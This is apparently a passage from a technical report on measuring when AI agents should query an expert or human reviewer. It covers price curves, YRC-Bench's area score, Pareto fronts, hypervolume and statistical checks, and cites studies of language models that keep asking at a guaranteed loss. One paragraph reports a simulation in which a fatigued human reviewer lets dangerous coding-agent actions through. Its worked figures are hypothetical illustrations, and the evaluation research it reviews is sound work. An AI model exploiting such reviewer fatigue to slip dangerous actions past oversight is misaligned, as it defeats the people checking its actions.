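For 0, 100, 300 and 1,000 queries, this limit equals the true return. For 200 queries, the limit is 960, reached at c = 0.1, while Ask-200's true return is 955. An operator could get 960 on average by tossing a coin before each run to choose between Ask-100 and Ask-300. This averages 200 queries per run, but the Ask-300 runs would exceed a hard budget of 200 queries.

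Restoring the catastrophe penalty changes all the prices at which the best setting switches. With L = 50, Never-ask earns 700 points before fees, Ask-100 earns 850, Ask-200 earns 905, Ask-300 earns 945 and Always-ask earns 1,000. Always-ask is best up to a price of 0.079, Ask-300 up to 0.4, Ask-200 up to 0.55, Ask-100 up to 1.5, and Never-ask above that. At c = 0.3, the best choice changes from 100 queries to 300 because the extra queries also prevent catastrophes.

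### The price implied by a budget

When a team has a fixed number of queries and pays no fee for each one, the extra return that one more query would bring is the budget's shadow price. In economics and optimisation, this is the price at which a buyer with no limit on quantity would choose to buy exactly the budgeted amount.

When the query budget can only change in discrete steps, its shadow price is a range. With L = 0, the first 100 queries add 0.5 points each and the next 200 would add 0.1 each, so someone would choose 100 queries at any price between 0.1 and 0.5. With L = 50, the same budget has a shadow price between 0.55 and 1.5.

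A team can compare this range with the cost of its reviewers' time. Suppose a point of return is worth $2 and a query takes $0.50 of a reviewer's time, so the price of a query is 0.25 points. If only return matters, a budget of 100 queries is better than 300, because it nets 925 points instead of 895. If each catastrophe also subtracts 50 points, a team with 100 queries would gain 45 points by moving to 300.

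Montreuil and colleagues' forecasting results at six fees form a measured price curve because they retuned their agent at each fee. Anyone designing a benchmark that covers many tasks also has to decide what the same price means in each task.

### How YRC-Bench sets its prices

Danesh and colleagues named their deferral benchmark YRC-Bench, for "yield and request control", and call its agent the novice. The novice and the expert each have their own policy, and a separate coordination policy decides which of them acts at each step. It takes as input the current state and internal features of the novice, such as the novice's confidence in its action, but no internal features of the expert.

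The benchmark has 19 environments, and in each one the test tasks differ from the training tasks. Three come from MiniGrid, a set of grid puzzles, where the novice might learn to find a key and open a door on a 5 × 5 grid and then be tested on an 8 × 8 grid. Eleven are video games from Procgen, with easy levels for training and hard ones for testing. Five are robot-arm tasks from CLIPort, where the test uses unfamiliar shapes and colours. In the puzzles and games, the expert is a policy trained on the test tasks, while in the robot tasks it is a program with hand-written rules.

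The fee for each step under the expert's control is a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step, R̄. Danesh and colleagues estimate R̄ by dividing the expert's mean return per test episode by its mean episode length. If the expert averages 10 points in 50 steps, R̄ is 0.2, and α = 0.5 makes the fee 0.1 points per step. The intended score for a step is

environment reward − α × R̄ × (1 if the expert is in control, 0 if not)

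The first version of the paper, from February 2025, omits the last factor from the formula. Read literally, that formula would deduct the same amount per step from an agent that never queries as from one that always does. The surrounding text, however, describes the deduction as the cost of querying the expert, and notes that an agent that delegates every step at α = 1 earns about zero.

Scaling the fee this way lets an evaluator use the same values of α in a short puzzle and a long game. It also assumes that an expert's time is worth more in environments where the expert earns more points. A reviewer's wage doesn't depend on those points, so an operator with real costs would have to convert them into a separate α for each task.

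Danesh and colleagues summarise a policy in one number by scoring it at six evenly spaced values of α, from 1/6 to 1, and taking the area under the curve through those points. They run 1,600 episodes at each value, compute the area 1,000 times from random samples of 256 episodes, and report the mean and standard deviation.

### Which methods led

The coordination policy's rule has to be chosen before the policy interacts with the expert. One family of methods turns the novice's action probabilities into a confidence score and yields control to the expert when the score falls below a threshold. Another method, Deep SVDD, models the training inputs and yields when a new input differs too much from them. A simpler method, Random, yields at each step with a fixed probability p.

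Someone still has to choose the threshold or the probability without access to the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues do this by simulating the test on the training tasks, using the novice as the expert and a deliberately undertrained copy as the novice. They left out environments where they couldn't make the undertrained copy's performance resemble the novice's performance on the test tasks.

The comparison covered 23 methods and used more than 2,600 trained policies. No method had the largest area under the curve in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and Random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Luck alone could produce such a spread, so the win counts give little reason to prefer any method. If the leader in each environment were drawn at random from the 23 methods, at least one method would lead in three or more environments about 75% of the time.

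Random's results also cast doubt on the confidence scores. If a score identified the steps where the novice needed help, yielding on those steps should beat yielding at random. In several environments, yielding by confidence score didn't beat Random, at least with the thresholds the rehearsal selected.

Danesh and colleagues looked for the cause by replacing one part of the procedure at a time. Choosing thresholds on the real test conditions instead of the rehearsal improved results noticeably in only two environments. Replacing the simple rules with a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning with the expert on the test tasks, improved results substantially in 10 of 19 environments. On a robot task of packing pairs of objects, the weakest of these networks scored 0.83, while the best ordinary method scored 0.73. No real entrant would have the advantage of this training, but the results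 show that much better decisions about when to ask were possible.

The later journal version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), uses the name YRC-0 for the problem of learning without the expert and keeps this way of diagnosing weak methods. The figures here come from the first version.

### The price range behind an area score

A coordination policy in this benchmark doesn't receive α as an input, so the same policy behaves the same way at all six prices, apart from chance. If it earns a return R per episode and gives the expert control for Q steps, its score is R − α × R̄ × Q, which is linear in α.

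The area under a straight line is its width times its height in the middle. The six values of α run from 1/6 to 1, with a middle and an average of 7/12, or about 0.58. The area is therefore

5/6 × (R − 7/12 × R̄ × Q)

The factor 5/6 is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by area gives the same order as ranking them by their score at α = 7/12. Testing these policies at other prices adds nothing to the ranking. The choice of price range determines which single price sets the order.

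The table shows how much this can matter in the running example. It gives each agent's average net score over four price ranges, with L = 0 and each agent's behaviour fixed. Always-ask earns 1 point per task, so R̄ is 1 and α equals c.

| Price range | Average price | Never-ask | Ask-100 | Ask-200 | Ask-300 | Always-ask |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 to 0.05 | 0.025 | 900 | 948 | 950 | 963 | 975 |
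| 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 900 | 945 | 945 | 955 | 950 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 900 | 925 | 905 | 895 | 750 |
| 1/6 to 1 | 0.583 | 900 | 892 | 838 | 795 | 417 |

A different agent scores best in each price range, from Always-ask in the top row to Never-ask in the bottom row. An evaluator who used any one of these ranges could say they had tested a variety of prices.

An agent that adapts to the price has a convex price curve, so its average score across prices is higher than its score at the average price. The difference can be small. Over prices from 0 to 0.5, an agent that always switched to the best of the five settings would average 928, only 3 points more than Ask-100, whose behaviour is fixed. The area under the price curve is therefore a weak test of whether an agent adapts to the price.

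A price range is easier to defend if it comes from the intended use. If a query will cost between 0.1 and 0.3 points in practice, scores at 0.8 are irrelevant. If some prices are more likely than others, the evaluator can give them more weight. When the agent's behaviour doesn't change with price, the weighted average score is again the score at the weighted average price. If the evaluator also publishes return and query counts separately at each price, readers can see whether the agent's behaviour changed with the price. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that real query costs may vary with time and context, which no single value of α captures.

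### Whether agents respond to the price

An agent that maximises its net score should never ask more often when the price goes up. Suppose it makes Q₁ queries and earns return R₁ at a low price c₁, and Q₂ and R₂ at a higher price c₂. It preferred its first choice at the low price and its second at the high one, so

R₁ − c₁Q₁ ≥ R₂ − c₁Q₂

R₂ − c₂Q₂ ≥ R₁ − c₂Q₁

Adding the two inequalities cancels the returns and leaves (c₂ − c₁) × (Q₁ − Q₂) ≥ 0, so Q₂ can't be larger than Q₁. This holds for any budget curve, including one with a dip like Ask-200's.

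Many language models fail this test. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 2,291 four-option multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model either picked an option or consulted an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point from either source, and consulting deducted a fixed fee plus a charge for waiting. The prompt stated both charges and the expert's accuracy, which was 60%, 80% or 95%. Combining three fees, six waiting charges and three accuracies gave 54 conditions.

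To work out what a score-maximising model would do, they first measured each model's confidence with a prompt that didn't mention an expert, and adjusted it to match how often the model was right. The model should then consult when

confidence < expert's accuracy − fixed fee − waiting cost

| Measurement | Expected-score rule | Range across the seven models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Change in asking when the waiting cost rises from 0 to 0.1 (percentage points) | −15.6 to −10.1 | −0.6 to +14.4 |
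| Change in asking when expert accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, with no costs (percentage points) | +42.0 to +72.4 | −4.3 to +5.6 |
| Share of questions on which the model asks, at a waiting cost of 0.8 | 0% | 20.3% to 96.2% |
| Share of questions on which the model asks, at a waiting cost of 1.5 | 0% | 20.8% to 94.1% |

Four of the seven models asked the expert 12 to 14 percentage points more often when waiting carried a penalty than when it carried none. At the smaller penalties, asking could still have been justified if the measured confidence was wrong and the model needed help. At a penalty of 1.5 points, asking is always worse than answering, because even a correct expert answer earns at most −0.5 points, while a wrong answer from the model itself earns 0. The model that asked on 94.1% of questions therefore gave up at least 0.47 points per question on average, however accurate its own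 answers would have been.

All seven models asked more often when they were less confident. With no waiting cost, they consulted on 38% to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth, and on 0% to 52% in their most confident tenth. They could tell to some extent which questions were hard, but they barely took account of the cost or quality of help. Such a model could have a respectable budget curve if someone else limited its queries, and still do badly when it has to respond to a price.

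You and colleagues included only models that asked on between 5% and 95% of questions when an 80%-accurate expert was free, so the seven exclude any model that almost never asks. They also turned off the models' reasoning mode and read each decision from the first token of the reply. A model that worked through the arithmetic first might do better.

A wider test covered 46 models from nine developers, including some available only through a company's interface. The expert was 80% accurate, and there was no fixed fee. At a waiting cost of 1.5, where asking guarantees a loss, the results showed with 95% confidence that 28 models asked on more than 5% of questions, including 16 that asked on more than half. The other 18 did not clear the 5% mark at that confidence level, so asking at a guaranteed loss is common but not universal. Some models answered only 100 questions at each price and would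 have had to ask on about a dozen of them to clear the mark. Models also gave their answers in different ways, so close comparisons between them are unreliable.

The wording of the price also affected the results. Mentioning that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points at stake, made five of the seven models ask more often, by 0.7 to 23 percentage points. Replacing a waiting cost with a fixed fee of the same size also changed some models' decisions. A language model's price curve is therefore specific to the prompt, and an evaluator should check it with at least one other wording.

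### Telling the model the answer

One possible explanation is that the models can't do the arithmetic. You et al. tested this with problems that gave only the model's accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost, with no question to answer. The models picked the higher-scoring action 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, compared with 50% for always choosing the same action. When the prompt supplied both expected scores, they were right 83.4% to 99.7% of the time, so many of their errors came from not working out which numbers to compare.

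Supplying the scores helped much less when the models also had to answer questions. You et al. tested three models on 512 science questions under two sets of prices and wordings, adding to each question a table with the model's confidence and the expected score from consulting. In the original set, the models' accuracy on their own answers fell by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points, and none had a statistically significant gain in score. Unrelated text of the same length lowered accuracy much less. An evaluator who adds such a table to the prompt may therefore change the model's return as well as its query rate.

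Training worked better. You et al. fine-tuned three models with three methods, including their own, which rewards the model for choosing the action with the higher expected score. They measured regret against that action. On new questions, with prices in the range used for training, regret fell by 59% to 87%, from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041.

Part of that improvement didn't require the model to read the price. In two controls, Qwen3-4B's regret fell by 51% when it trained with the waiting cost fixed at 0.2, and by 56% when it trained on prompts whose stated terms didn't match the correct decisions. The main method cut regret by 80%. A model that has learned only to ask less often will have lower regret on any test where asking is usually a mistake.

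The trained models also became less consistent. You and colleagues gave them sets of three conditions that had different accuracies and costs but the same expected score from consulting, so the decision should have been the same in all three. The models' decisions differed within 5% to 10% of these sets before training and 11% to 31% after. This may not be a step backwards, because a model can be consistent by ignoring accuracy and cost. A model that always asks is perfectly consistent, and the two controls were inconsistent in fewer than 1% of sets because they barely responded to either. The trained models had begun to respond to accuracy and cost, but not only through the expected score.

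Training also made one model worse at prices above those in the training prompts, which used waiting costs of up to 0.4. At costs from 0.4 to 0.7, training reduced regret for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it but increased it for SmolLM3-3B, by 0.031 to 0.095 points per question. Testing at prices beyond the training range would catch this kind of failure.

### Leaving the price to a separate rule

Another solution is to have a simple program, rather than the model, decide when to consult the oracle. You et al. tested this on 2,000 trivia questions, where eight models could either answer or consult a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which was right about 64% of the time. They stored both answers to every question, and the program chose between them by comparing the model's confidence with the expected score from consulting. The program earned 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the models' own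 choices. Both used the same stored answers, so the whole gain came from choosing the source better.

The size of that gain depends on the price range, as the area score in YRC-Bench does. You et al. averaged the gain over 18 conditions, 12 of which charged for consulting the expert. In four of those 12, the charge was 0.8 or 1.5 points, more than the expert's answer was worth on average. A model that asks at any price does especially badly in those four conditions, so a benchmark with lower prices would probably report a smaller gain.

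The averaging method can also change the effective price. The six waiting costs were 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.45, 0.8 and 1.5. For an agent that ignores them, a plain average of the six scores equals its score at a price of 0.51. The area under the curve, divided by its width, equals its score at 0.75, because the higher prices are further apart and so get more weight.

The program hardly needed to identify which questions were difficult. You and colleagues replaced its estimate for each question with a single number, the model's overall accuracy on separate questions, so that it consulted on either every question or none in a given condition. The gain was 0.185 to 0.276 points, about the same as with the per-question estimates or slightly larger. The trivia test therefore measured whether an agent responds to the price, and gave little credit for choosing the right questions. An evaluator can measure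 that ability by giving every agent the same number of queries and comparing each agent's return with that of an agent that uses its queries at random.

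## Reporting a Pareto front instead of one score

A price curve still combines return and queries into one number at each price. If an agent's users disagree about prices, the evaluator can keep the measures separate and report a Pareto front, which contains every agent that no other agent dominates.

### Dominance and how to find the front

Agent A dominates agent B if A earns at least as much return, makes no more queries and causes no more catastrophes, and is strictly better on at least one of these. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that, however someone weighs the measures, some agent on the Pareto front is best for them, as long as they are never less satisfied when one measure improves and none worsens. They also argue that an engineer who fixes the weights in advance is making a decision that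 belongs to someone else, such as the government that runs a reservoir.

To find the front, you can sort the agents by number of queries, fewest first, breaking ties by higher return and then by fewer catastrophes. An agent is off the front if any agent above it has at least as much return and no more catastrophes, unless the two have identical results on all three measures.

In the running example, this procedure removes no agents, because as queries rise from 0 to 1,000, return rises from 900 to 1,000 and expected catastrophes fall from 4 to 0. It would remove an agent that asked about 100 tasks at random. That agent would earn 910 points and, if its queries prevented a tenth of Never-ask's catastrophes, cause an expected 3.6 catastrophes. Ask-100 makes the same number of queries but earns 950 points and causes an expected 2. The front doesn't favor one set of priorities over another, but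 it also doesn't help people choose among the agents that remain.

Each added measure makes it less likely that one agent dominates another. If 20 agents' rankings were unrelated from one measure to the next, the front would contain an average of 3.6 agents with two measures and 7.3 with three.

Only another agent that makes no queries can dominate never-ask, so it is hard to remove from the front however badly it performs. Always-ask usually sits at the other end, but only if the oracle stays reliable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. A program screened 125 actions that a coding agent might take, and either allowed each one or passed it to the reviewer. In one version, the reviewer judged the first 25 actions perfectly, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further action, down to a minimum of 20%. When the program passed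 on 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When it passed on all of them, 57% got through, so always asking was worse on both measures. This result depends on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured in people.

### Agents that are best at no price

An agent on the front is supported if some set of positive weights gives it the highest weighted score. With L = 0, Ask-200 is unsupported because no query price makes it the best choice. On a plot of return against queries, the straight line from Ask-100 to Ask-300 passes through 960 at 200 queries, and Ask-200 lies below the line at 955.

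Including catastrophes can change this. Ask-200 has the highest net score when c is between

0.15 + 0.005L and 0.05 + 0.01L

Ask-300 does better below this range, and Ask-100 does better above it. The range exists only when L is above 20, and it runs from 0.4 to 0.55 when L = 50. An agent may therefore look unsupported only because the evaluator left out a measure on which it does well.

If Ask-200 earned exactly 960, it would lie on the line and tie with both neighbours at c = 0.1, but it would never be the sole best choice. *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026) notes that definitions of "supported" vary, so evaluators who use the term should define it. A search that maximises net score at many prices can still miss every unsupported agent. In optimisation problems with whole-number choices, most undominated solutions may be unsupported,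 according to *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019).

### Randomising between two agents

If only average return and average queries count, tossing a coin before each run to choose between Ask-100 and Ask-300, as in the price-curve example, dominates Ask-200. The choice of pair matters, because using Always-ask for a fifth of runs and Never-ask for the rest also averages 200 queries but gives an average return of only 920. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) makes both points, and adds that no policy can dominate a mixture on the outer boundary formed by the supported policies. An operator who is willing to randomise and cares only about averages can therefore ignore unsupported agents.

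Averages may be of little use to someone who needs every run to go well. Suppose an operator needs a return of at least 952 from no more than 200 queries, and each agent gets the same results in every run. Ask-200 always meets this requirement, but the coin toss never does, because Ask-100 earns only 950 and Ask-300 makes 300 queries.

Hayes and colleagues distinguish between judging the average outcome and averaging the judgements of each outcome. The first suits a commuter whose relaxed employer lets early days make up for late ones, and the second suits a commuter who pays a fine for each late arrival. The two methods agree when the judgement is a weighted sum, as the net score is, but otherwise they can favour different policies. Hayes and colleagues also describe a random policy for a dam that might open the gates and drain the whole reservoir. They would rule it out even if its other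 outcomes were ideal, because the flood would be catastrophic for the nearby town.

In the running example, the coin toss has 1.25 expected catastrophes per run and Ask-200 has 1, so the coin toss doesn't dominate Ask-200 once catastrophes count. But the coin toss has a slightly higher survival probability, 37.1% against 36.8%, because more of its catastrophes fall in the same runs. Tossing the coin before every task would keep each run close to 200 queries, assuming that the agents handle each task separately, but would lower survival to about 29%. The 37.1% is an average over the coin's two outcomes, so someone who deploys an agent only once gets one with either a 14% or a 61% chance of surviving.

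### Hypervolume and its reference point

An agent with several settings has a front of its own, and two agents' fronts can cross. Researchers often compare fronts by hypervolume, the size of the region that a front dominates, measured from a reference point with poor results. With only return and queries, the hypervolume of a single setting is the area of a rectangle:

(return − reference return) × (reference queries − queries)

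The table compares Ask-100 and Ask-300 as if each had one setting.

| Reference point | Ask-100 | Ask-300 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Return 900, 1,000 queries | 45,000 | 49,000 |
| Return 850, 1,000 queries | 90,000 | 84,000 |
| Return 900, 400 queries | 15,000 | 7,000 |

Ask-300 wins in the top row. Lowering the reference return by 50 points or the reference queries by 600 reverses the order, although neither agent has changed.

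A common rule sets the reference point slightly beyond the worst results on the front. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) uses a margin of a tenth of the range on each measure. With all five agents in the comparison, the reference point is a return of 890 and 1,100 queries, and Ask-300 scores 64,000 to Ask-100's 60,000. Removing Always-ask moves the reference point to a return of 893 and 330 queries, which reverses the ranking of the other two agents: Ask-100 scores 13,110 and Ask-300 scores 2,310.

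The reference point also controls how much the ends of a front count. In the top row of the table, Never-ask and Always-ask each have an area of zero because each has the worst value on one measure. Their contributions grow as the reference point moves further away. *R2-based Hypervolume Contribution Approximation* (2018) explains this effect for fronts in general.

Hayes and colleagues recommend summaries other than hypervolume because a given increase in it has no clear value to a user. When they trained a controller for a simulated reservoir, one training step nearly doubled its policies' expected utility but raised hypervolume by only 30%.

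### Expected utility and caps

Expected utility is the average score users would get if each chose the best setting for their own preferences. For the net score, the evaluator states how likely each price is, finds the best setting's score at each price, and averages those scores, weighted by likelihood. With L = 50 and all prices from 0 to 1 equally likely, the five agents, treated as settings of one agent, have an expected utility of 825.3. Removing Ask-200 lowers it to 824.7. The largest loss from this removal at any one price, which Hayes and colleagues call the maximal utility loss, is 7.5 points, at c = 0.475. Evaluators should report this figure too, because an average can hide a large loss for a few users.

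With L = 0, removing Ask-200 doesn't change expected utility, because nobody would choose it at any price. But removing it would lower hypervolume from 59,500 to 59,000, with a reference point of 900 points and 1,000 queries. A setting can therefore raise hypervolume even if it is useless to anyone who judges by the net score.

Expected utility needs no reference point, which *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts as an advantage. The evaluator must instead choose a distribution of prices, but can base it on what reviewers actually cost. The calculation also assumes that users know their price before they choose a setting.

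The evaluator can also report the best return under caps on queries and catastrophes. With at most 250 queries and 1 expected catastrophe, the best choice is Ask-200. If the catastrophe cap falls to 0.5, no agent qualifies, which an operator would find useful to know before deployment. Every agent on the front is the best choice under some pair of caps, because if the caps equal its own numbers of queries and catastrophes, any agent that met them and earned more would dominate it. Caps can therefore select unsupported agents, which no price would select.

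*The Oversight Game* (2025) analyses a strict version that allows only policies with no chance of an unsafe action, then picks the one with the lowest oversight cost. In the running example, only Always-ask would qualify, so it would be chosen despite its 1,000 queries.

### Fronts from two coding experiments

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models ask for missing information. They removed or obscured several necessary details in each of 300 tasks, half of them database queries and half software engineering. A simulated human supplies a detail only if the model's question targets it.

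The table lists ten models by how many questions they asked on the database tasks, and gives the share of tasks each solved within three attempts. Trinh and colleagues published question counts for four of the models. The other six counts, marked "est.", are calculated from the share of missing details each model asked about, the share of its questions that were relevant, and the average of 3.99 missing details per task. The same calculation reproduces the four published counts.

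| Model | Questions per task | Tasks solved | On the front? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0 | 5% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 17% | Yes |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 2.1 (est.) | 14% | No, GPT-5.4 dominates it |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.6 (est.) | 29% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 (est.) | 27% | No, Kimi K2.6 dominates it |
| Grok 4.20 | 4.0 (est.) | 9% | No, Kimi K2.6 dominates it |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 39% | Yes |
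| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.8 (est.) | 39% | No, Claude Opus 4.6 dominates it |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 35% | No, Claude Opus 4.6 dominates it |
| GLM-5.1 | 10.5 (est.) | 33% | No, Claude Opus 4.6 dominates it |

The front has only four of the ten models, so dominance is more helpful here than in the running example. The front also depends on the tasks. In software engineering, GPT-5.5 solved 32% of tasks with about 4.5 questions each, while Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15% and about 4.6 questions. The benchmark doesn't count catastrophes, so these fronts don't show which model is safest.

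In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) traced a front for a single model. They trained a small coding model under seven limits on its average number of questions, then tested it on 417 problems with flawed instructions. Without this training, the model asked 0.856 questions per problem and its code passed 69.0% of the tests. With a limit of 0.75, the better of two training runs asked 0.782 questions and passed 76.1%, so it dominated the original model. Limits of 0 and 0.25 gave worse results than the original, and limits above 1 brought no further gain.

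Some of this improvement came from better code. When the original model and the one trained with a limit of 0.75 each asked exactly one question, the trained model still passed 7.1 percentage points more tests. The front therefore compares whole agents and doesn't isolate their skill at deciding when to ask.

### When dominance is not established

Every point on a measured front is an estimate. Trinh and colleagues used 150 database tasks, of which Claude Opus 4.6 solved 59 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 53. This difference would be significant at the 5% level in an exact paired test only if Gemini solved none of the tasks that Claude failed. The scores alone therefore don't establish that Claude dominates Gemini, even though Claude asked fewer questions.

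Whether an agent is supported can be even less certain. Rajput and Vogelstein trained the model with a limit of 0.5 twice, and the two versions passed 68.3% and 71.9% of tests. The model with a limit of 0.75 asked 0.782 questions and passed 76.1%. At that number of questions, a straight line from the 0.5 model to the model with a limit of 1 reaches 76.0% or 76.7%, depending on the version, so the 0.75 model lies just above one line and below the other.

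Repeating an experiment can also change the front. *AURA* (2026) measures how the quality of an agent's responses changes with the number of times it may probe its surroundings. In a pilot with one random seed, two probes were best. With three seeds, the front of quality against delay contained only zero probes and one probe.

An evaluator can show this uncertainty by drawing a confidence region around each agent's point. One method is to resample the test tasks with replacement many times, recalculate all the measures each time, and draw a region that contains 95% of the results. Resampling whole tasks preserves any correlation between the measures, which can arise when hard tasks cause both more queries and more catastrophes. If only separate intervals are available, a 98.3% interval for each of three measures gives a box with at least 95% confidence overall. If an agent's results also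 vary between training runs, the evaluator needs to resample those runs too.

Two agents' regions can overlap even when one agent is reliably better, because the same tasks may be difficult for both. To test dominance, the evaluator should compare the agents task by task on each measure. Rajput and Vogelstein claimed dominance for the limit of 0.75 only after both training runs produced significantly fewer questions and significantly better test results than the original model. If every measure must pass its own 5% test, comparing one pair of agents needs no further correction, but an evaluator who searches through many pairs needs a stricter threshold.

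A statistical test can't prove that two agents are exactly equal, so the evaluator should also state how small a difference is negligible. With a limit of 1 question, Rajput and Vogelstein's better model passed 77.8% of tests, compared with 69.0% for the original, but it asked an average of 0.859 questions, 0.003 more than the original. Under the strict definition of dominance, the better model doesn't dominate the original because of that 0.003 difference.

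Catastrophes are the hardest measure to compare because they are rare. In a run of 1,000 tasks, the agent that asks about 100 random tasks has 3.6 expected catastrophes, while Ask-100 has 2. If each agent completes one separate run, the first has fewer catastrophes about 18% of the time, and having fewer is enough to put it on the observed front. The evaluator needs about 17,000 tasks per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level.

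If an agent had no catastrophes in the test, resampling shows no uncertainty in its catastrophe rate, because every resample also has none. The evaluator should use the 3/n bound instead. Suppose two agents each complete 1,000 tasks without a catastrophe, and the first has a higher return and makes fewer queries. The first agent's true catastrophe rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000 while the second's is close to zero, so the evaluator can say that the first dominates on return and queries but not on all three measures.

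## Testing a metric with agents that always ask or never ask

A precise metric can still rank a useless agent first. To check for this before testing any real agent, the evaluator can calculate the scores of an agent that always asks, one that never asks and one that asks at random. None of these agents can tell a hard decision from an easy one, so if one of them ranks first, the metric isn't measuring judgement about when to ask.

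Real agents can come close to these extremes. Many of the models that You et al. tested kept asking even when asking guaranteed a lower score. One model in a planning benchmark described below hardly asked at all.

### Three conditions for a sound metric

1. No trivial agent wins at every price in the plausible range.
2. The agent that always asks wins when queries are free and the oracle is perfect.
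3. The agent that never asks wins when queries have a price and no answer could change a decision.

The first condition tests the tasks and prices as well as the formula. If always asking wins at every plausible price, the benchmark can't show which agent asks well, even though the formula may be fine and queries may just be cheap enough for an agent to rely on the oracle for everything.

Under the second condition, other agents may tie with the one that always asks, but none should beat it. This assumes that asking gets the agent the answer it needs, as it does when the oracle takes over the decision. An agent that has to write its own questions can ask constantly and still learn little. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tested whether language models ask about standing rules that they will need in later sessions. In four models that asked by choice, 10.1% to 22.4% of questions were about such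 a rule. When models had to ask a question in every session, the share was 6.0% to 10.4% for the seven that complied. If agents write their own questions, the evaluator should therefore also run an agent that receives every answer at the start.

The third condition catches metrics that give credit for asking itself.

### Return, net score and gain per query

The table applies three metrics to the running example, with c = 0.3 and L = 50 for the net score. Random-100 is the earlier agent that queries the oracle on 100 randomly chosen tasks and has 3.6 expected catastrophes. Gain per query is the return above Never-ask's 900, divided by the number of queries.

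| Agent | Return | Net score | Gain per query |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never-ask | 900 | 700 | 0/0 |
| Random-100 | 910 | 700 | 0.10 |
| Always-ask | 1,000 | 700 | 0.10 |
| Ask-100 | 950 | 820 | 0.50 |
| Ask-300 | 970 | 855 | 0.23 |

Return alone fails the first condition because Always-ask scores highest whatever the query cost. It also fails the third because, if no answer could change a decision, every agent would have the same return, so Always-ask is not penalized for making 1,000 useless queries.

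The net score meets the second and third conditions. At c = 0, Always-ask scores 1,000 and the next best agent, Ask-300, scores 945. If answers change nothing, the agents' scores differ only by the fees, so Never-ask scores highest. Whether the net score meets the first condition depends on the prices tested. With L = 50, a selective agent is best at any price between 0.079 and 1.5, but an evaluator who tested only prices up to 0.05 would find Always-ask best at every one.

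The three trivial agents tie at 700 because 0.3 is the price at which asking about everything just pays for itself. An agent that asks about a random share p of the tasks has a net score of

700 + p × (300 − 1,000c)

which lies on the straight line between Never-ask and Always-ask. At c = 0.3 the bracket is zero, so an agent can rise above 700 only by choosing the right tasks to ask about. An evaluator who wants to measure that skill with a single price can use this break-even price. The formula also shows that random asking can't beat both of the other trivial agents when each task stands alone.

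Gain per query fails the second condition. Even when queries are free, Ask-100 ranks above Always-ask, which ties with Random-100 for the lowest ratio in the table. An agent that gained 1 point from a single query would rank above them all, even though its return would be only 901. Never-ask has a ratio of 0/0, so the evaluator also has to make up a value for it.

*StarBench* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a ratio of this kind for models that play battles from the video game *Honkai: Star Rail*. Before each battle, the model can ask one question, which a program answers from public game guides. The "effect" of asking is the average change in score from the previous battle to the battle where the model asked. "Efficiency" is the effect divided by the expected number of questions in eight battles. The effect is already an average per question, so efficiency divides by the number of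 questions twice.

In battles against a single boss, GPT-4o-mini asked 52.5% of the time, with an effect of 82.8 and an efficiency of 19.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked 22.5% of the time, with an effect of 49.4 and an efficiency of 27.4. Claude was more efficient because it asked less often, even though its average gain per question was smaller.

Comparing each battle with the one before it also breaks the third condition. Suppose an agent scores 0 or 100 with equal chance, whatever advice it gets. If it asks only after a 0, its next score averages 50, so useless advice has a measured effect of 50. This is a risk in the boss battles, where Zhang and colleagues report that models typically waited for a failure before asking.

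For an agent that asks before every battle, the changes add up to its last score minus its first, so advice that helped equally in all eight battles would have an effect of about zero. The published effects for such agents don't fit this formula. In one score-chasing mode, Gemini 1.5 Flash has an effect of 2,000, which would require its score to rise by 14,000 between the first battle and the eighth. Its average score in that mode was also 2,000, so the published effect appears to be the average score.

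### When full delegation earns nothing at the top price

YRC-Bench, the deferral benchmark from the section on price curves, sets its fee so that always handing control to the expert earns about zero at the highest price, α = 1. This rule determines how an agent that always asks compares with one that never asks.

Let R_E be the expert's average return per episode and R_N the novice's. An agent that delegates every step pays α × R_E in fees per episode, so the two agents' scores are

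Always-ask: (1 − α) × R_E

Never-ask: R_N

Always asking and never asking score the same at α = 1 − R_N/R_E. If the novice earns 90% as much as the expert, never asking scores higher at any α above 0.1.

The area under each line, for prices from 0 to 1, is R_E/2 for always asking and R_N for never asking. Always asking therefore ranks higher exactly when the novice earns less than half the expert's return. YRC-Bench's prices run from 1/6 to 1 and average 7/12, so an agent that always asks averages 5/12 × R_E. On that grid, always asking ranks higher only when the novice earns less than 5/12 (about 42%) of the expert's return.

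Suppose the expert earns 10 points and the novice 4.5. Always asking averages 5 points over prices from 0 to 1, which is better than never asking, but only 4.17 over prices from 1/6 to 1, which is worse. A selective agent has to beat the better of these two strategies, so the evaluator should publish both scores for every environment.

The rule works only if the expert's average reward is positive. In a task that only deducts points, such as one point per step until the agent finishes, the fee would be negative, so the agent would earn points by asking.

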